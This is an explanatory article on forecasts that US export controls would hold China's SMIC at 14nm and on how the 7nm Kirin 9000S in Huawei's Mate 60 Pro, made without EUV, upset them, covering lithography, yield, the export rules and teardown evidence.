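# Forecasts that US export controls would hold SMIC at 14nm, and the Kirin 9000S

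## Chip generations, lithography and the US rules

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) is China's largest contract chipmaker, which means it makes chips that other companies design. From 2020 the United States used export controls to keep SMIC from making advanced chips. Many analysts expected the company to stay near the chip generation the industry labels 14nm, or to make more advanced 7nm chips only in small numbers. On 29 August 2023 the Chinese electronics company Huawei launched a phone, the Mate 60 Pro, whose main processor, the Kirin 9000S, turned out to be a 7nm chip. Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon had designed the chip, and SMIC had made it.

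How badly the Kirin 9000S damaged the forecasts depends on what each one claimed. A forecast could claim that SMIC could not make 7nm chips at all, could not make them at a profitable yield, or could not make them in large numbers. A working chip in a phone refutes only the first claim. Telling the three apart requires knowing roughly how a factory prints a chip, and what the US rules restricted and when.

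### What 14nm and 7nm mean

A node is a generation of chip manufacturing, and its number is a label. The industry used to give each node a number about 0.7 times the previous one, as Mark Bohr of Intel explained in *Let's clear up the node naming mess*, because shrinking every length to 0.7 of its old value halves the area (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.49), so twice as many transistors fit. By that pattern, 7nm is two generations after 14nm, with 10nm in between, and fits about four times as many transistors in the same area.

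Real processes have followed the pattern only loosely. At Intel's 22nm node, in 2011, the transistor gates were 26nm long and the half-pitch (half the distance from one line to the next) was 40nm, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Node Is Nonsense*. Paolo Gargini, an Intel veteran, told the magazine that the node number by then had "absolutely no meaning". In 2021 Intel renamed an improved version of its 10nm process "Intel 7", and EEJournal's *Intel Welcomes You to the Angstrom Era* attributed the change partly to marketing.

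To decide whether a chip is "7nm", analysts measure how closely its transistors and wires are spaced and compare the result with processes that already carry the label. They can't look for a feature that measures seven nanometres, because the label doesn't refer to one. The comparison is especially important for SMIC because the names of the processes that followed its 14nm, N+1 and N+2, don't include a nanometre figure.

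The rules also refer repeatedly to FinFETs. In an older, planar transistor, current runs through a flat channel, and the gate that switches it on and off sits on top. As channels got shorter, current leaked through even when the transistor was switched off. A FinFET raises the channel into a thin upright fin and wraps the gate around three sides of it, which restores the gate's control over the current. Most manufacturers made this change at the node they called 16nm or 14nm. The change is hard, but a company with a working 14nm process has already made it, and 7nm chips also use FinFETs. Going from 14nm to 7nm is harder mostly because the lines have to be printed much closer together.

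### Printing a fine layer, with EUV and without it

A factory builds a chip layer by layer on a silicon wafer. For each layer it coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, shines light on the film through a mask that carries the pattern, washes away the parts that the light has changed, and etches whatever now lies bare underneath. How fine a pattern one exposure can print depends mostly on the light:

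half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens takes in. The factor k₁ covers everything else. Engineers can lower it towards 0.25, but not below 0.25 in a single exposure.

The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193nm light and reach an NA of 1.35 by keeping water between the lens and the wafer. That gives a half-pitch of about 36nm in theory and 38nm in practice, so the lines can repeat no more closely than about every 76nm. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines have a much lower NA, 0.33, but their 13.5nm light brings the half-pitch down to about 13nm.

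In the 16nm process of Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest contract chipmaker, the tightest wires repeat about every 64nm. In its first 7nm process, the tightest wires repeat about every 40nm and the fins about every 30nm. An EUV machine can print the 40nm wires in one exposure. A DUV machine can't print even the 64nm wires in one exposure, so a 14nm-class factory already has to build up some layers from several patterns. A 7nm factory has to do this for many more layers, and more elaborately.

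This is called multi-patterning. The simplest version splits a layer between two masks, each with every second line. The factory prints and etches the first set of lines, coats the wafer again, lines up the second mask with the gaps, and prints and etches the second set there. The second pattern has to land within a few nanometres of its intended position, or neighbouring lines touch.

A subtler version avoids that problem for the lines themselves. For wires that repeat every 40nm it goes like this:

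1. The factory prints ridges that repeat every 80nm, which one DUV exposure can manage.
2. It deposits a thin, even film over everything, including the sides of the ridges.
3. It etches straight down. This clears the film from the tops and the gaps but leaves a thin wall standing on each side of every ridge.
4. It dissolves the ridges. Two walls now stand where each ridge stood, 40nm apart, and serve as the mask for etching the layer below.
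5. It makes one or more further exposures to cut the lines wherever the circuit needs a break.

A DUV factory gets fins 30nm apart by treating the walls as new ridges and repeating steps 2 to 4, which halves the spacing again.

Replacing one EUV exposure thus takes perhaps two to four DUV exposures, with deposition, etching, cleaning and inspection steps between them. Because each wafer keeps returning to the same scarce machines, a factory with a given number of DUV scanners finishes fewer wafers a month. Each added step is also another chance for a stray particle or a misplaced line to ruin a chip. The slower output is relevant to the claim about volume and the added defects to the claim about yield, but neither makes a 7nm chip impossible.

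It was public knowledge that 7nm chips could be made without EUV before the United States put any restriction on SMIC. TSMC was mass-producing them that way by 2018, according to *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. TSMC's early 7nm production had reached a yield of 76 percent in 2017, and the company added EUV to the process only later. In late 2018, Apple and Huawei were the only companies in the world selling phones with 7nm processors, and TSMC made the chips for both.

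TSMC had shown that a very capable manufacturer could make 7nm chips at a profit with DUV machines, but this did not settle whether SMIC could do the same under sanctions. TSMC could buy any machine it wanted and call in the maker's engineers when something broke. Intel could too, yet it did not ship its DUV-based 10nm process in volume until 2019, about three years later than planned.

### Yield

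Yield is the share of the chips on a finished wafer that work. The simplest model of it assumes that fatal defects fall on the wafer at random, with an average of D per square centimetre. A chip with an area of A square centimetres then catches A × D defects on average, and the chance that it catches none at all is

yield = exp(−A × D)

Defect densities from different steps add up, so a step that adds a density d multiplies the yield by exp(−A × d), and a process with many more steps has to keep each one cleaner to reach the same yield. Large chips also lose much more yield than small ones made with the same process. This is partly why phone makers tend to move to a new node first, while makers of AI chips, which are far larger, wait roughly two years for the defect rate to fall, as CSIS notes.

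The formula is approximate. Real defects tend to cluster, which leaves more chips without any, so a factory's yield is usually somewhat higher than exp(−A × D) for a given average defect density. Yields also start low on any new process and rise with practice, so a yield figure is of little use without a date.

There is no fixed yield at which production becomes "commercial". A factory spends the same on a wafer however many of its chips work, so halving the yield doubles the cost of each working chip. Whether the business survives that depends on how much the buyer, or a government backing the buyer, will pay.

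### The rules, from Huawei's listing to October 2022

The US Commerce Department controls exports through its Bureau of Industry and Security. The bureau's Entity List names organisations to which nobody may send items covered by US export law without a licence. *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), effective 16 May 2019, added Huawei and 68 of its affiliates outside the United States, including HiSilicon. It cited an indictment accusing Huawei of breaking US sanctions on Iran, and set a "presumption of denial" for licences, meaning that applicants should expect a refusal.

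The listing left a large gap. US export law did not cover most chips that TSMC made in Taiwan to HiSilicon designs, even if TSMC used American machines to make them. Huawei kept ordering such chips for another year.

Commerce closed the gap in two steps, through the foreign direct product rule. The first step took effect on 15 May 2020. The Federal Register notice, *Export Administration Regulations* (2020), gives the example of a foundry (a contract chip factory) outside the United States. If equipment essential to making the chip is a product of specified US technology, and the design comes from Huawei or a listed affiliate, the chip falls under US law and needs a licence before it can go to Huawei. Chips already in production could still ship until 14 September 2020.

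The first step still allowed Huawei to buy chips that others had designed. The second, on 17 August, ended this by applying the control to a chip from such a plant "no matter from whose design", as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) put it. Together the two rules cut Huawei off from TSMC. Their wording also covered Chinese foundries, since it applied to any plant outside the United States that depended on the specified technology. On paper, SMIC therefore needed a licence to supply Huawei with chips made on American machines.

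Blocking EUV exports depended on the Dutch government, because the only company that sells complete EUV machines, ASML, is Dutch. The machines were already on the control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among several dozen countries, so the Dutch government could block a shipment by withholding a licence, without writing a new rule. According to CSIS, the Trump administration reportedly reached an informal agreement with the Dutch in early 2020 to withhold the licence. Industry sources told the think tank that ASML was by then ready to ship EUV machines to China, and that SMIC was planning to develop an EUV process with European research laboratories. After the refusal, SMIC could get past 14nm only by multi-patterning with DUV.

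The Bureau of Industry and Security added SMIC to the Entity List on 18 December 2020. *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020) added 77 names, and for sixty of them the bureau presumed denial of every application. For SMIC and ten related companies, it presumed denial only for items "uniquely required for production of semiconductors at advanced technology nodes", which it defined as 10nm and below, including EUV technology. It would judge applications for all other items case by case.

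The standard was new, and Orrick's *The New "Uniquely Required" Standard of U.S. Export Licensing Policy for SMIC* (2021) observed that it applied only to SMIC and its affiliates. *Commerce Adds Seventy Seven Parties to Export Blacklist*, a note from the law firm Hughes Hubbard, pointed out that the bureau had not specified which items the standard covered. The standard's reach depended heavily on the word "uniquely", since nearly all the machines that make 7nm chips can also make 14nm chips.

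The rules of 7 October 2022 were much broader. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) added section 744.23, which applies to all of China and depends on what a factory makes. A licence is required to send any item covered by US export law if the sender knows it will be used to develop or produce chips at a Chinese facility whose logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory) use "a non-planar transistor architecture" or come from a production node of "16/14 nanometers or less". The bureau reviews licence applications with a presumption of denial, except for plants whose owners have their headquarters in the United States or certain allied countries.

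A chip meets that test if it satisfies either condition, though people often summarise the threshold as "14nm FinFET", as if it had to meet both. Every FinFET is non-planar, so a factory that makes FinFET logic chips is covered whatever number it gives its process. The section also covers much chipmaking equipment when the exporter does not know what the buyer's factory makes. From 12 October a companion section extended the licence requirement to Americans who service machines in such factories, even machines that US export law does not otherwise cover.

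SMIC was already making chips at 14nm, and so was past this threshold, when the rule arrived. CSIS has given two dates for that production, both before the rule. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, written just after the rules came out, says SMIC reached mass production only in 2022, while the later CSIS paper says its 14nm chips were commercially available in 2019. The later paper is probably right, since it gives output figures for SMIC's 14nm plant of 3,000 wafers a month in late 2019 and 6,000 by June 2020. Because SMIC was already producing at 14nm, CSIS read the rule as an attempt to push Chinese chipmaking below its existing level and put SMIC's 14nm line out of business, whereas earlier US policy had sought only to keep China two generations behind.

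The 10nm line of 2020 and the 16/14nm line of 2022 are regulatory thresholds that mark what US officials wanted to prevent. In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it "intends to limit" China's ability to obtain the means of making such chips. An official can draw a line at 14nm while expecting a determined company to get past it, late and at great expense. If they had worked perfectly, the 2020 terms would have stopped SMIC at 14nm, while the 2022 rule would have taken 14nm away as well. A forecast that the controls would hold SMIC at 14nm therefore can't be derived from the October 2022 text and had to rest on a separate judgement about SMIC's machines and engineers.

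## What was forecast before August 2023

Unqualified forecasts that SMIC would stop at 14nm are hard to find before August 2023. The most pessimistic analysts expected SMIC to lose even its 14nm business. Others accepted that SMIC could make a 7nm chip but doubted that it could reach a commercial yield or produce large numbers. By the summer of 2023, several research firms expected Huawei to sell phones with a SMIC 7nm chip, and their estimates differed mainly in the number of phones.

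### Plans and first doubts, 2020 and 2021

In 2020, before Washington had restricted SMIC itself, Goldman Sachs forecast that the company would move from 14nm to 12nm that year, start producing 7nm chips not until 2023 and reach 5nm in 2025. Communications Today's *China goes all out to progress chipmaking leading to 7nm chips* reports the forecast but does not give the bank's reasons.

SMIC's own timetable was faster. It was already working on 7nm in 2018 and 2019, as Dan Hutcheson recalled in *SEMICON West. SMIC's 7nm Chips. EUV changing Fab Economics*. Hutcheson is an analyst at TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to find out who made them and how. In early 2020, SMIC announced the 7nm process and scheduled trial production for the end of that year.

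SMIC called this process N+1, and people disagreed from the start about whether it should be called 7nm. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese SMIC Tapes Out First N+1 '7 nm' Chip*, SMIC promised up to 20 percent more speed or 57 percent less power than its 14nm process, and up to 2.7 times as many transistors in the same area. An advance of two full generations would have meant about four times as many transistors. An EE Times article, reposted by Design-Reuse as *SMIC Graduating from 14nm to Something Sort of Akin to 7nm*, said a true jump from 14nm to 7nm would have been "an extraordinary leap". SMIC aimed N+1 mainly at cheap, low-power chips.

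In September 2020 the US Commerce Department told some American suppliers by letter that they now needed a licence to sell to SMIC. Soon afterwards Innosilicon, a Chinese chip designer, completed the first design for SMIC's N+1 process and sent it for manufacture. These two events led to the first sharp disagreement among analysts.

Szeho Ng of the investment bank China Renaissance thought SMIC's stock of spare parts and materials would last three to six months. Ng assumed that the US government would refuse most licences. Ng's base case was that "its FinFET businesses will largely halt", and that SMIC would refit the equipment to make chips at 28nm to 90nm. SMIC's 14nm chips use FinFETs, so Ng was forecasting a retreat from 14nm.

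According to this argument, SMIC was vulnerable because the machines that deposit, etch, clean and measure come mainly from American companies. It could still buy DUV lithography machines from ASML. Japanese and European substitutes for the American machines existed, but Tom's Hardware explained that putting a different machine into a production line means reworking the whole sequence of steps. A factory that can't get one machine or spare part in time may have to stop the line.

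Other analysts whom the magazine cited thought N+1 and its successor N+2 used nearly the same machines as SMIC's 14nm process. Both processes therefore had a fair chance of finding customers between 2021 and 2023 if SMIC had stockpiled enough machines and parts. SMIC had told analysts in mid-2020 that a large share of its 14nm equipment could make more advanced chips, according to Bloomberg's *China's Top Chipmaker Makes Big Tech Advances Despite US Curbs* (2022).

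In December 2020, the market research firm TrendForce expected SMIC to begin mass production of N+1 in 2021 and, probably, of N+2 in 2022. It considered N+2 roughly equivalent to TSMC's 7nm. In *China's Semiconductor Progress to Be Impacted Once Again* (2020), TrendForce said both dates depended on SMIC getting the equipment and technology it needed from the United States.

Eleven days later the Commerce Department put SMIC on the Entity List. In the announcement, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said the aim was to keep SMIC from using American technology to "enable indigenous advanced technology levels". SMIC told the Hong Kong stock exchange that the listing would have a "material adverse effect" on its research and new capacity at 10nm and below.

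Several brokers took SMIC at its word and were optimistic about its prospects. Jefferies upgraded the company's Hong Kong shares to "buy" because it expected SMIC to concentrate on older chips, which were in short supply and cost much less to develop. Wang Fang of Minsheng Securities also expected a shift to chips above 28nm, according to Asia Financial's *US Entity List inclusion a potential blessing for SMIC*. These forecasts were about where SMIC would invest, not whether it was able to make more advanced chips.

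Arisa Liu of the Taiwan Institute of Economic Research came closest to forecasting that SMIC would be held at 14nm. Pan reported in *Beijing's biggest chip-making champion SMIC faces uncertain future after US blacklisting* that Liu thought SMIC could return to advanced nodes only once the deadlock between the United States and China had eased.

Contrary evidence appeared that same week, when Liang Mong-song, the co-chief executive who had led SMIC's push into advanced chips, resigned. According to Taiwanese media, he wrote in his resignation letter that SMIC had finished developing its 7nm process and planned trial mass production for April 2021. Outsiders had some reason to discount the letter because Liang was defending his own record, but his claims were specific and he had run the work.

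No crowd forecast from before the Mate 60 Pro appears to have addressed 7nm. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How will the percentage of SMIC revenue from 28 nm chips* (2021), which ran from August 2021 to April 2022, the central estimate was that chips at 28nm and smaller would make up 24 percent of SMIC's revenue in the second half of 2024. That figure combines 28nm, 14nm and 7nm chips, so it doesn't indicate whether SMIC would get past 14nm. The forecasting site Metaculus opened *Will a Chinese fab achieve volume production at &lt;N nm nodes* (2023) in December 2023, after the phone's launch, and limited it to 5nm and below.

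### The MinerVa chip, July 2022

In July 2022 TechInsights reported that it had found a SMIC 7nm chip inside a Bitcoin mining machine sold by MinerVa Semiconductor, a small Chinese company. Bloomberg noted that MinerVa's website gave July 2021 as the start of mass production but didn't name the manufacturer. If that date is right, SMIC was selling 7nm chips about seven months after it went on the Entity List and two years before the Mate 60 Pro.

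The mining chip measured 4.6 by 4.2 millimetres, according to 3DTested's *China's SMIC Shipping 7nm Chips, Reportedly Copied TSMC's Tech*. It was good evidence that SMIC could print 7nm features but weak evidence that SMIC had a complete 7nm process. Mining repeats one calculation, so the chip is mostly copies of one logic circuit, with very little memory. A phone processor also needs large blocks of fast memory, and engineers have to shrink the memory cells separately from the logic. *SMIC shipping 7nm ICs* quotes TechInsights as saying that the chip "likely demonstrates the logic part but not the bitcell aspect" (a bitcell stores one bit). TechInsights called the chip a low-volume product and a possible stepping stone to a true 7nm process.

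The mining chip's small size also made its yield a poor guide to the yield of larger chips. If a process leaves one fatal defect per square centimetre, the simple formula gives a chip of 0.193 square centimetres a yield of exp(−0.193), or about 82 percent. A phone processor of one square centimetre yields exp(−1), or about 37 percent. SMIC could therefore have had a respectable yield on the mining chip while still being far from able to make a phone chip profitably.

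A second TechInsights study, *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment*, supported the 7nm label by finding many similarities between SMIC's process and TSMC's 7nm process. TechInsights estimated that SMIC took two years to get from 14nm to 7nm. TSMC took three years to get there from 16nm, and Samsung took five from 14nm, according to eeNews Europe's *SMIC process is 7nm says Tech Insights*.

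The study's title claimed more than a teardown can establish. Jason Abt, also of TechInsights, explained that the firm's analysis reveals a chip's structures, materials and dimensions but cannot identify the machines that made it. Abt's *SMIC's Next Generation Process* claimed only that SMIC could have made the chip with DUV machines, which are widely available.

Scotten Jones, who writes about chip manufacturing, made the clearest case for the 7nm label. In *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean* (2022), Jones called SMIC's process a 7nm "class" process because it fit 89 million transistors into a square millimetre, very close to the density of TSMC's and Samsung's first 7nm processes. Its fins were further apart than in TSMC's 10nm process, and its gates and wires were no closer together, so by those measurements alone it looked like a 10nm process with looser spacing. SMIC reached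 the higher density by designing more compact logic cells.

Hutcheson pointed out that SMIC had announced the chip's process two years earlier, but admitted that "many, including myself, didn't believe it was commercially feasible". Peter Clarke, a journalist who covers the chip industry, argued in *Misplaced outrage over near-7nm SMIC chip* that informed people had fully expected the chip, since designs for the process had been public knowledge for a long time. He thought the US embargo had so far amounted to a ban on EUV machines, which would make 7nm chips more expensive but wouldn't prevent them. The two accounts are compatible, because someone could know that a 7nm chip was coming and still doubt that anyone could sell it at a sensible price.

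The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that Republicans on the House Foreign Affairs Committee had accused the Bureau of Industry and Security of ignoring national security. A Commerce Department spokesperson told Bloomberg that the administration would work with allies to remain "generations ahead of competitors in advanced semiconductor technology", a goal that did not specify how far SMIC itself might advance.

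The chip also prompted new forecasts, which disagreed about volume. Abt expected SMIC's 7nm production capability to be "very limited", because making such chips without EUV is complicated. Dylan Patel, who runs the newsletter SemiAnalysis, expected SMIC to expand 7nm production "over time to very large volumes", since almost all the machines it used at 14nm would also work at 7nm. But in SemiAnalysis' *China's SMIC Is Shipping 7nm Foundry ASICs*, he doubted that SMIC could get beyond 7nm without EUV. Patel identified the process as N+2, while TechInsights lists it as N+1 in *MinerVa Semiconductor MINERVA7 Bitcoin ASIC SMIC N+1 7 nm FinFET*.

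Jones made the most precise technical forecast. He wrote that if SMIC tightened its spacings to match TSMC's first 7nm process and kept its compact cells, it would have a second-generation 7nm process, possibly a 6nm one. He thought this "could be a reasonable goal for SMIC for 2023" without an EUV machine. He considered even 5nm possible in theory, though expensive and hard to design for. He did not predict SMIC's yield or wafer volume.

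### After the October 2022 rules

The rules of 7 October 2022 made many analysts more pessimistic again. Gregory Allen of CSIS read them as an attempt to push Chinese chipmaking below its existing level, but he was more cautious about whether they would work. He wrote that without American spare parts and support teams, SMIC's advanced factories "may be forced to slow or halt production". If those factories kept running, he thought other Chinese factories were unlikely to join them in advanced production soon. He also noted that China had been buying chipmaking equipment far faster than demand justified, and that the consequences of this hoarding were "not yet clear".

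Analysts did not agree on what Washington wanted. Rhodium Group's *Appendix Freeze in Place* (2022) summarised the aim as freezing China's chip industry where it stood, which is milder than pushing it back. US officials spoke in general terms. National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan wanted "as large of a lead as possible", according to Gordon's *U.S. aims to cripple China's ability to make advanced chips* (2022). Alan Estevez, the under secretary in charge of export controls, spoke of "precluding them from advancing to the most advanced levels" in his opening remarks at CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022). These statements describe goals and do not predict what SMIC would be making a year later.

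In November 2022, Eric Chen of DIGITIMES Research, a Taiwanese market research firm, expected the US rules to "grind China's advanced IC and process developments to a halt". In *US tech sanctions on China and effects*, he predicted that China's process technology would stop at 7nm and its most advanced production would stay at 28nm. He listed SMIC's 14nm process as already in volume production and its 7nm process as still in development, so his forecast implied falling back from 14nm. Chen accepted that SMIC knew how to make 7nm chips, but said it would not be able to sustain production without American machines and engineers.

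IDTechEx, a British research firm, came closer to claiming that SMIC could not make such chips at all. In an assessment published by Semiconductor Digest, it said making advanced logic chips was "unachievable" without advanced equipment, software and help from the suppliers' engineers. It described SMIC's 10nm and 7nm processes as still in research and development, although the MinerVa chip had been public since July. IDTechEx also assumed that SMIC could no longer get any equipment or service from allied suppliers such as ASML. This was an overstatement in October 2022, when the new rules were only American and Estevez was still negotiating with the Netherlands and Japan.

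Other forecasts from that autumn were too vague to test against a 7nm chip. RANE, a risk consultancy, predicted that the controls would end Xi Jinping's hopes of closing the gap with foreign rivals in the short term. RANE's *The U.S. Deals China's Semiconductor Sector With Its Biggest Blow Yet* (2022) also stated that no Chinese company had mass-produced 14nm chips, though Allen wrote the same month that SMIC had done so in 2022. Analysts told EE Times that the rules would set Chinese chipmakers back by generations. One of them, Brett Simpson of Arete Research, thought the rules had "probably stymied" the industry's advance for now (Patterson, *U.S. Chip Sanctions "Put Temporary Checkmate on China"*, 2022).

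The most categorical wording came from Reuters, which wrote in December 2022 that US controls were making it "impossible to produce advanced chips" at SMIC, in a passage quoted by CNA, an American research organisation. The quoted passage does not define "advanced".

Most of the pessimists focused on what equipment SMIC could still buy and who would repair it. Patel, like the analysts Tom's Hardware cited in 2020, started from the machines already in SMIC's factories. The October rules could block new sales and force American engineers to leave, but they could not remove machines SMIC already owned. The forecasts therefore depended on how many suitable machines SMIC had and how long it could keep them running, and outsiders had little information about either.

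### The expected Huawei chip, June to August 2023

On 2 June 2023 Counterpoint, a market research firm based in Hong Kong, predicted that Huawei would bring back its Kirin processors that year, with 5G, using SMIC's N+1 process. Counterpoint expected a yield below 50 percent, which would limit Huawei to between two and four million chips in 2023. It thought the chips would go into mid-range phones rather than Huawei's flagship Mate and P series. Counterpoint later deleted its forward-looking comments to avoid misunderstanding, according to Asia Times.

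On 12 July, Reuters reported, in a story carried by TechCentral, that three unnamed research firms said Huawei should be able to get 5G chips from SMIC. One, which may well have been Counterpoint, gave the same figures as Counterpoint, a yield below 50 percent and two to four million units. Another thought shipments could reach ten million but gave no details. Even ten million was small for Huawei, which had shipped 240.6 million smartphones in 2019.

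Doug Fuller, who studies the chip industry at Copenhagen Business School, told Reuters that the chips were "going to be costly" with such a yield. He said Huawei could absorb the cost if it wished, but he did not expect the chips to compete on price. Donnie Teng of Nomura Securities put the yield at about 50 percent. "The chip being available and the chip being commercially ready are different things," he told Nikkei, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's Breakthrough 7nm Chips Projected at 50% Yield*. Teng also understood that Huawei was willing to invest heavily to get its chips back.

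Asia Times estimated how many chips SMIC could make for Huawei from SMIC's capacity. It assumed that SMIC could process 10,000 wafers a month at close to 7nm, that each wafer held 300 chips, and that Huawei got all of them. That makes 36 million chips a year before defects, or 10.8 million working chips at a 30 percent yield and 18 million at 50 percent. The 30 percent figure came from a research note on a Chinese website and the wafer count from unnamed technology writers, so both were uncertain. The assumption of 300 chips per wafer was cautious, since a 300mm wafer has room for more than 600 chips of one square centimetre.

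By the same arithmetic, four million working chips would take about 27,000 wafers at a 50 percent yield, less than three months of production at the rate Asia Times assumed. At a 30 percent yield, they would take about 44,000 wafers, or a little over four months. A poor yield alone does not explain Counterpoint's lower number. Counterpoint probably also expected a late start, or a smaller share of SMIC's wafers for Huawei.

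The forecasters were less sure about which phone would carry the chip, and when. Reuters's sources thought Huawei could produce 5G versions of a flagship model before the end of 2023 and would likely launch new phones in early 2024. Nikkei reported on 27 July that Huawei's 5G phones would not go on sale until 2024. On 14 June, Huawei had denied a rumour that the coming Mate 60 would support 5G. But on 16 August, thirteen days before the launch, TechNode's *Huawei's 5G handset future* (2023) discussed what a 5G phone with a SMIC 7nm chip would be like and who would buy it.

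## The Mate 60 Pro, its chip and why the controls had not stopped it

Huawei put the Mate 60 Pro on sale on 29 August 2023 without advance notice. Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, whose department runs the export controls, was visiting China at the time. The phone's specifications advertised satellite calls but did not describe the processor, and neither Huawei nor SMIC immediately answered questions about it, according to Reuters' *Teardown of Huawei's new phone shows China's chip breakthrough* (2023). Buyers posted teardown videos, along with speed tests suggesting that the phone could download data faster than top 5G phones.

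Speed tests couldn't show whether SMIC had made the Mate 60 Pro's chip, because the phone might have used a chip Huawei had stockpiled. Huawei built up that stock before the US rules cut it off from TSMC in September 2020, and had since sold small batches of 5G phones that used it.

### What the teardown found

TechInsights obtained a phone for its laboratory in Ottawa. By Monday 4 September, it had told Reuters it had concluded that SMIC made the processor, the Kirin 9000S, with N+2, SMIC's second-generation 7nm process.

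To identify a chip, a teardown laboratory strips off the packaging, reads the markings on the bare piece of silicon (the die) and photographs the layout of its circuits. It then cuts through the die and examines the cross-section with electron microscopes. The spacing of the fins, gates and lowest wires gives the node. Two factories at the same node will differ in their materials, the shapes of their transistors and the layout of their basic cells, so analysts can identify the maker by comparing these details with those of its earlier chips.

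TechInsights measured the die at 107 square millimetres, 2 percent larger than the 105 of the Kirin 9000, which TSMC had made for Huawei in 2020 with its 5nm process. Other evidence showed that the processor was a new chip rather than a relabelled Kirin 9000. The die had different markings and a different layout, with processor cores that Huawei had designed itself, according to TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s GFCV120 SMIC 7nm (N+2) FinFET Process Advanced CMOS Essentials*. Its smallest features were finer than those of SMIC's 14nm process but coarser than any TechInsights had seen at 5nm, and the spacing of its gates, fins and lower wires matched 7nm. A 7nm process fits fewer transistors into a given area than a 5nm one, so the new chip almost certainly has fewer than the Kirin 9000.

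TechInsights attributed the chip to SMIC from "various identifying features on the die", which its announcement did not list. Yole Group's *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s SoC in HUAWEI Mate 60 Pro* examined the chip with CT scans, X-ray analysis of its materials and several kinds of microscope. It confirmed that the chip was made differently from the Kirin 9000, but only "assumed" that the process was SMIC's N+2. This was a safe assumption, because no other Chinese foundry was known to have a 7nm process.

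The most important difference between the Kirin 9000S and the MinerVa mining chip of 2022 was that the Kirin had SRAM, the dense on-chip memory a phone processor needs. TechInsights' *SMIC 7nm N+2 in Huawei Mate 60 Pro* describes it as the first commercial chip the firm had found that combined SRAM cells with a Chinese process this advanced made without EUV. The chip also integrated a 5G modem, graphics and image processing. The doubts about whether N+1 should be called 7nm mostly did not apply to N+2. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis put N+1 at about 10nm and N+2 at about 7nm in ChinaTalk's *Huawei, SMIC, and Future of Export Controls*.

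After this, nobody could reasonably maintain that SMIC was unable to make a 7nm phone processor. But examining the chip could not establish its yield, cost or production volume. A chip in a finished phone has already passed the factory's tests, and the laboratory never sees the ones that failed. The chip would look the same under a microscope whether nine in ten had worked or only one in ten, and whether SMIC had made ten thousand or ten million. Yole Group's analysts estimated the chip's cost, but they had to assume a yield.

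Some analysts tried to infer more from the images. Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023), in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, argued that the fins and wires looked too clean and straight for a process with a very poor yield, though they admitted that none of their evidence was "bullet proof". While its tests were still under way, TechInsights went further and associated the new process with "the ability to manufacture at scale", which no measurement of a die can establish.

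### The machines SMIC already had

Gregory Allen's CSIS paper on the phone gives the fullest account of why the controls had not prevented the chip. He argued that SMIC had legally bought nearly everything it needed before the October 2022 rules. Industry sources told him that a factory moving between 14nm and 10nm or below can sometimes reuse more than 90 percent of its equipment. Hardly any machine therefore met the "uniquely required" test in SMIC's Entity List terms. Suppliers pointed this out when they applied for licences, and the Commerce Department frequently granted them. Some machines that American companies built in Singapore or Malaysia did not need a licence.

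The licensing record supports him. Between November 2020 and April 2021 the department approved 188 licences for sales to SMIC, worth nearly $42 billion, according to a Reuters analysis that Allen cites. Actual sales were probably much lower, since a licence sets only the maximum a supplier may ship, but the number of approvals shows how little the listing blocked. Allen's sources said the department denied nearly all applications for SMIC's most advanced factories after August 2021. By then SMIC may already have been selling the MinerVa chip.

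SMIC had also been buying more than it immediately needed. Equipment makers called their Chinese customers "non-market demand" because they bought for strategic reasons rather than to meet orders. Allen thought SMIC had stockpiled machines and possibly spare parts, though he had no inventory to prove it. Work on N+2 had begun by early 2020, so much of the development was done before October 2022. In his view, SMIC's problem in 2021 was a lack of practice with machines it already owned. His sources said that it also had significant foreign technical advice, and that it continued to get advice from non-Americans after October 2022.

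Later reporting backed up the main point. Koc and Hawkins (2024), in *U.S. chipmaking gear helped make the advanced processor in Huawei's new premium*, reported that SMIC had made the chip with machines from ASML and the American companies Applied Materials and Lam Research. Some of their sources, all anonymous, said SMIC had obtained the American machines before October 2022.

Allen also blamed the allies for imposing their controls late. Japan's took effect in July 2023 and the Dutch ones in September, with a grace period until January 2024. In the meantime SMIC could buy machines and parts from both countries. China's imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5.0 billion in the same months of 2023, mostly from the Netherlands and Japan. But a 7nm wafer spends months in the factory, and new machines take time to install and adjust, so equipment that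 arrived in June 2023 can't have made chips for a phone that went on sale in August. The imports are better evidence of how much SMIC could make later. Earlier Dutch and Japanese deliveries mattered more for the first chips, as did continued servicing by engineers from both countries, who could still work on many machines in China after the Americans had left.

The memory-chip maker YMTC is a rough comparison. In December 2022 the Commerce Department put YMTC on the Entity List with a presumption of denial for all items, a far stricter listing than SMIC's, and YMTC had to abandon plans for its most advanced product, at least for a time. This suggests that a stricter listing could have hurt SMIC too, but not that it would have stopped SMIC from making 7nm chips. Allen himself doubted that even a complete ban on American sales would shut SMIC's advanced factories, and by late 2023 press reports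 described YMTC as confident enough to restart advanced production.

### Loose licences and diverted tools

In *Tech War or Phony War*, Doug Fuller (2023) of Copenhagen Business School blamed what happened after October 2022, calling the Mate 60 Pro's chip "a direct result of loose licensing". A source close to American equipment makers told him that the Bureau of Industry and Security was widely approving licences with little regard for its own technical standards. When SMIC could not get a licence for its advanced Shanghai factory, it ordered in the name of its older factories, even for equipment that only the Shanghai factory could plausibly use. Outside vendors, some of them probably SMIC subsidiaries, ordered the spare parts.

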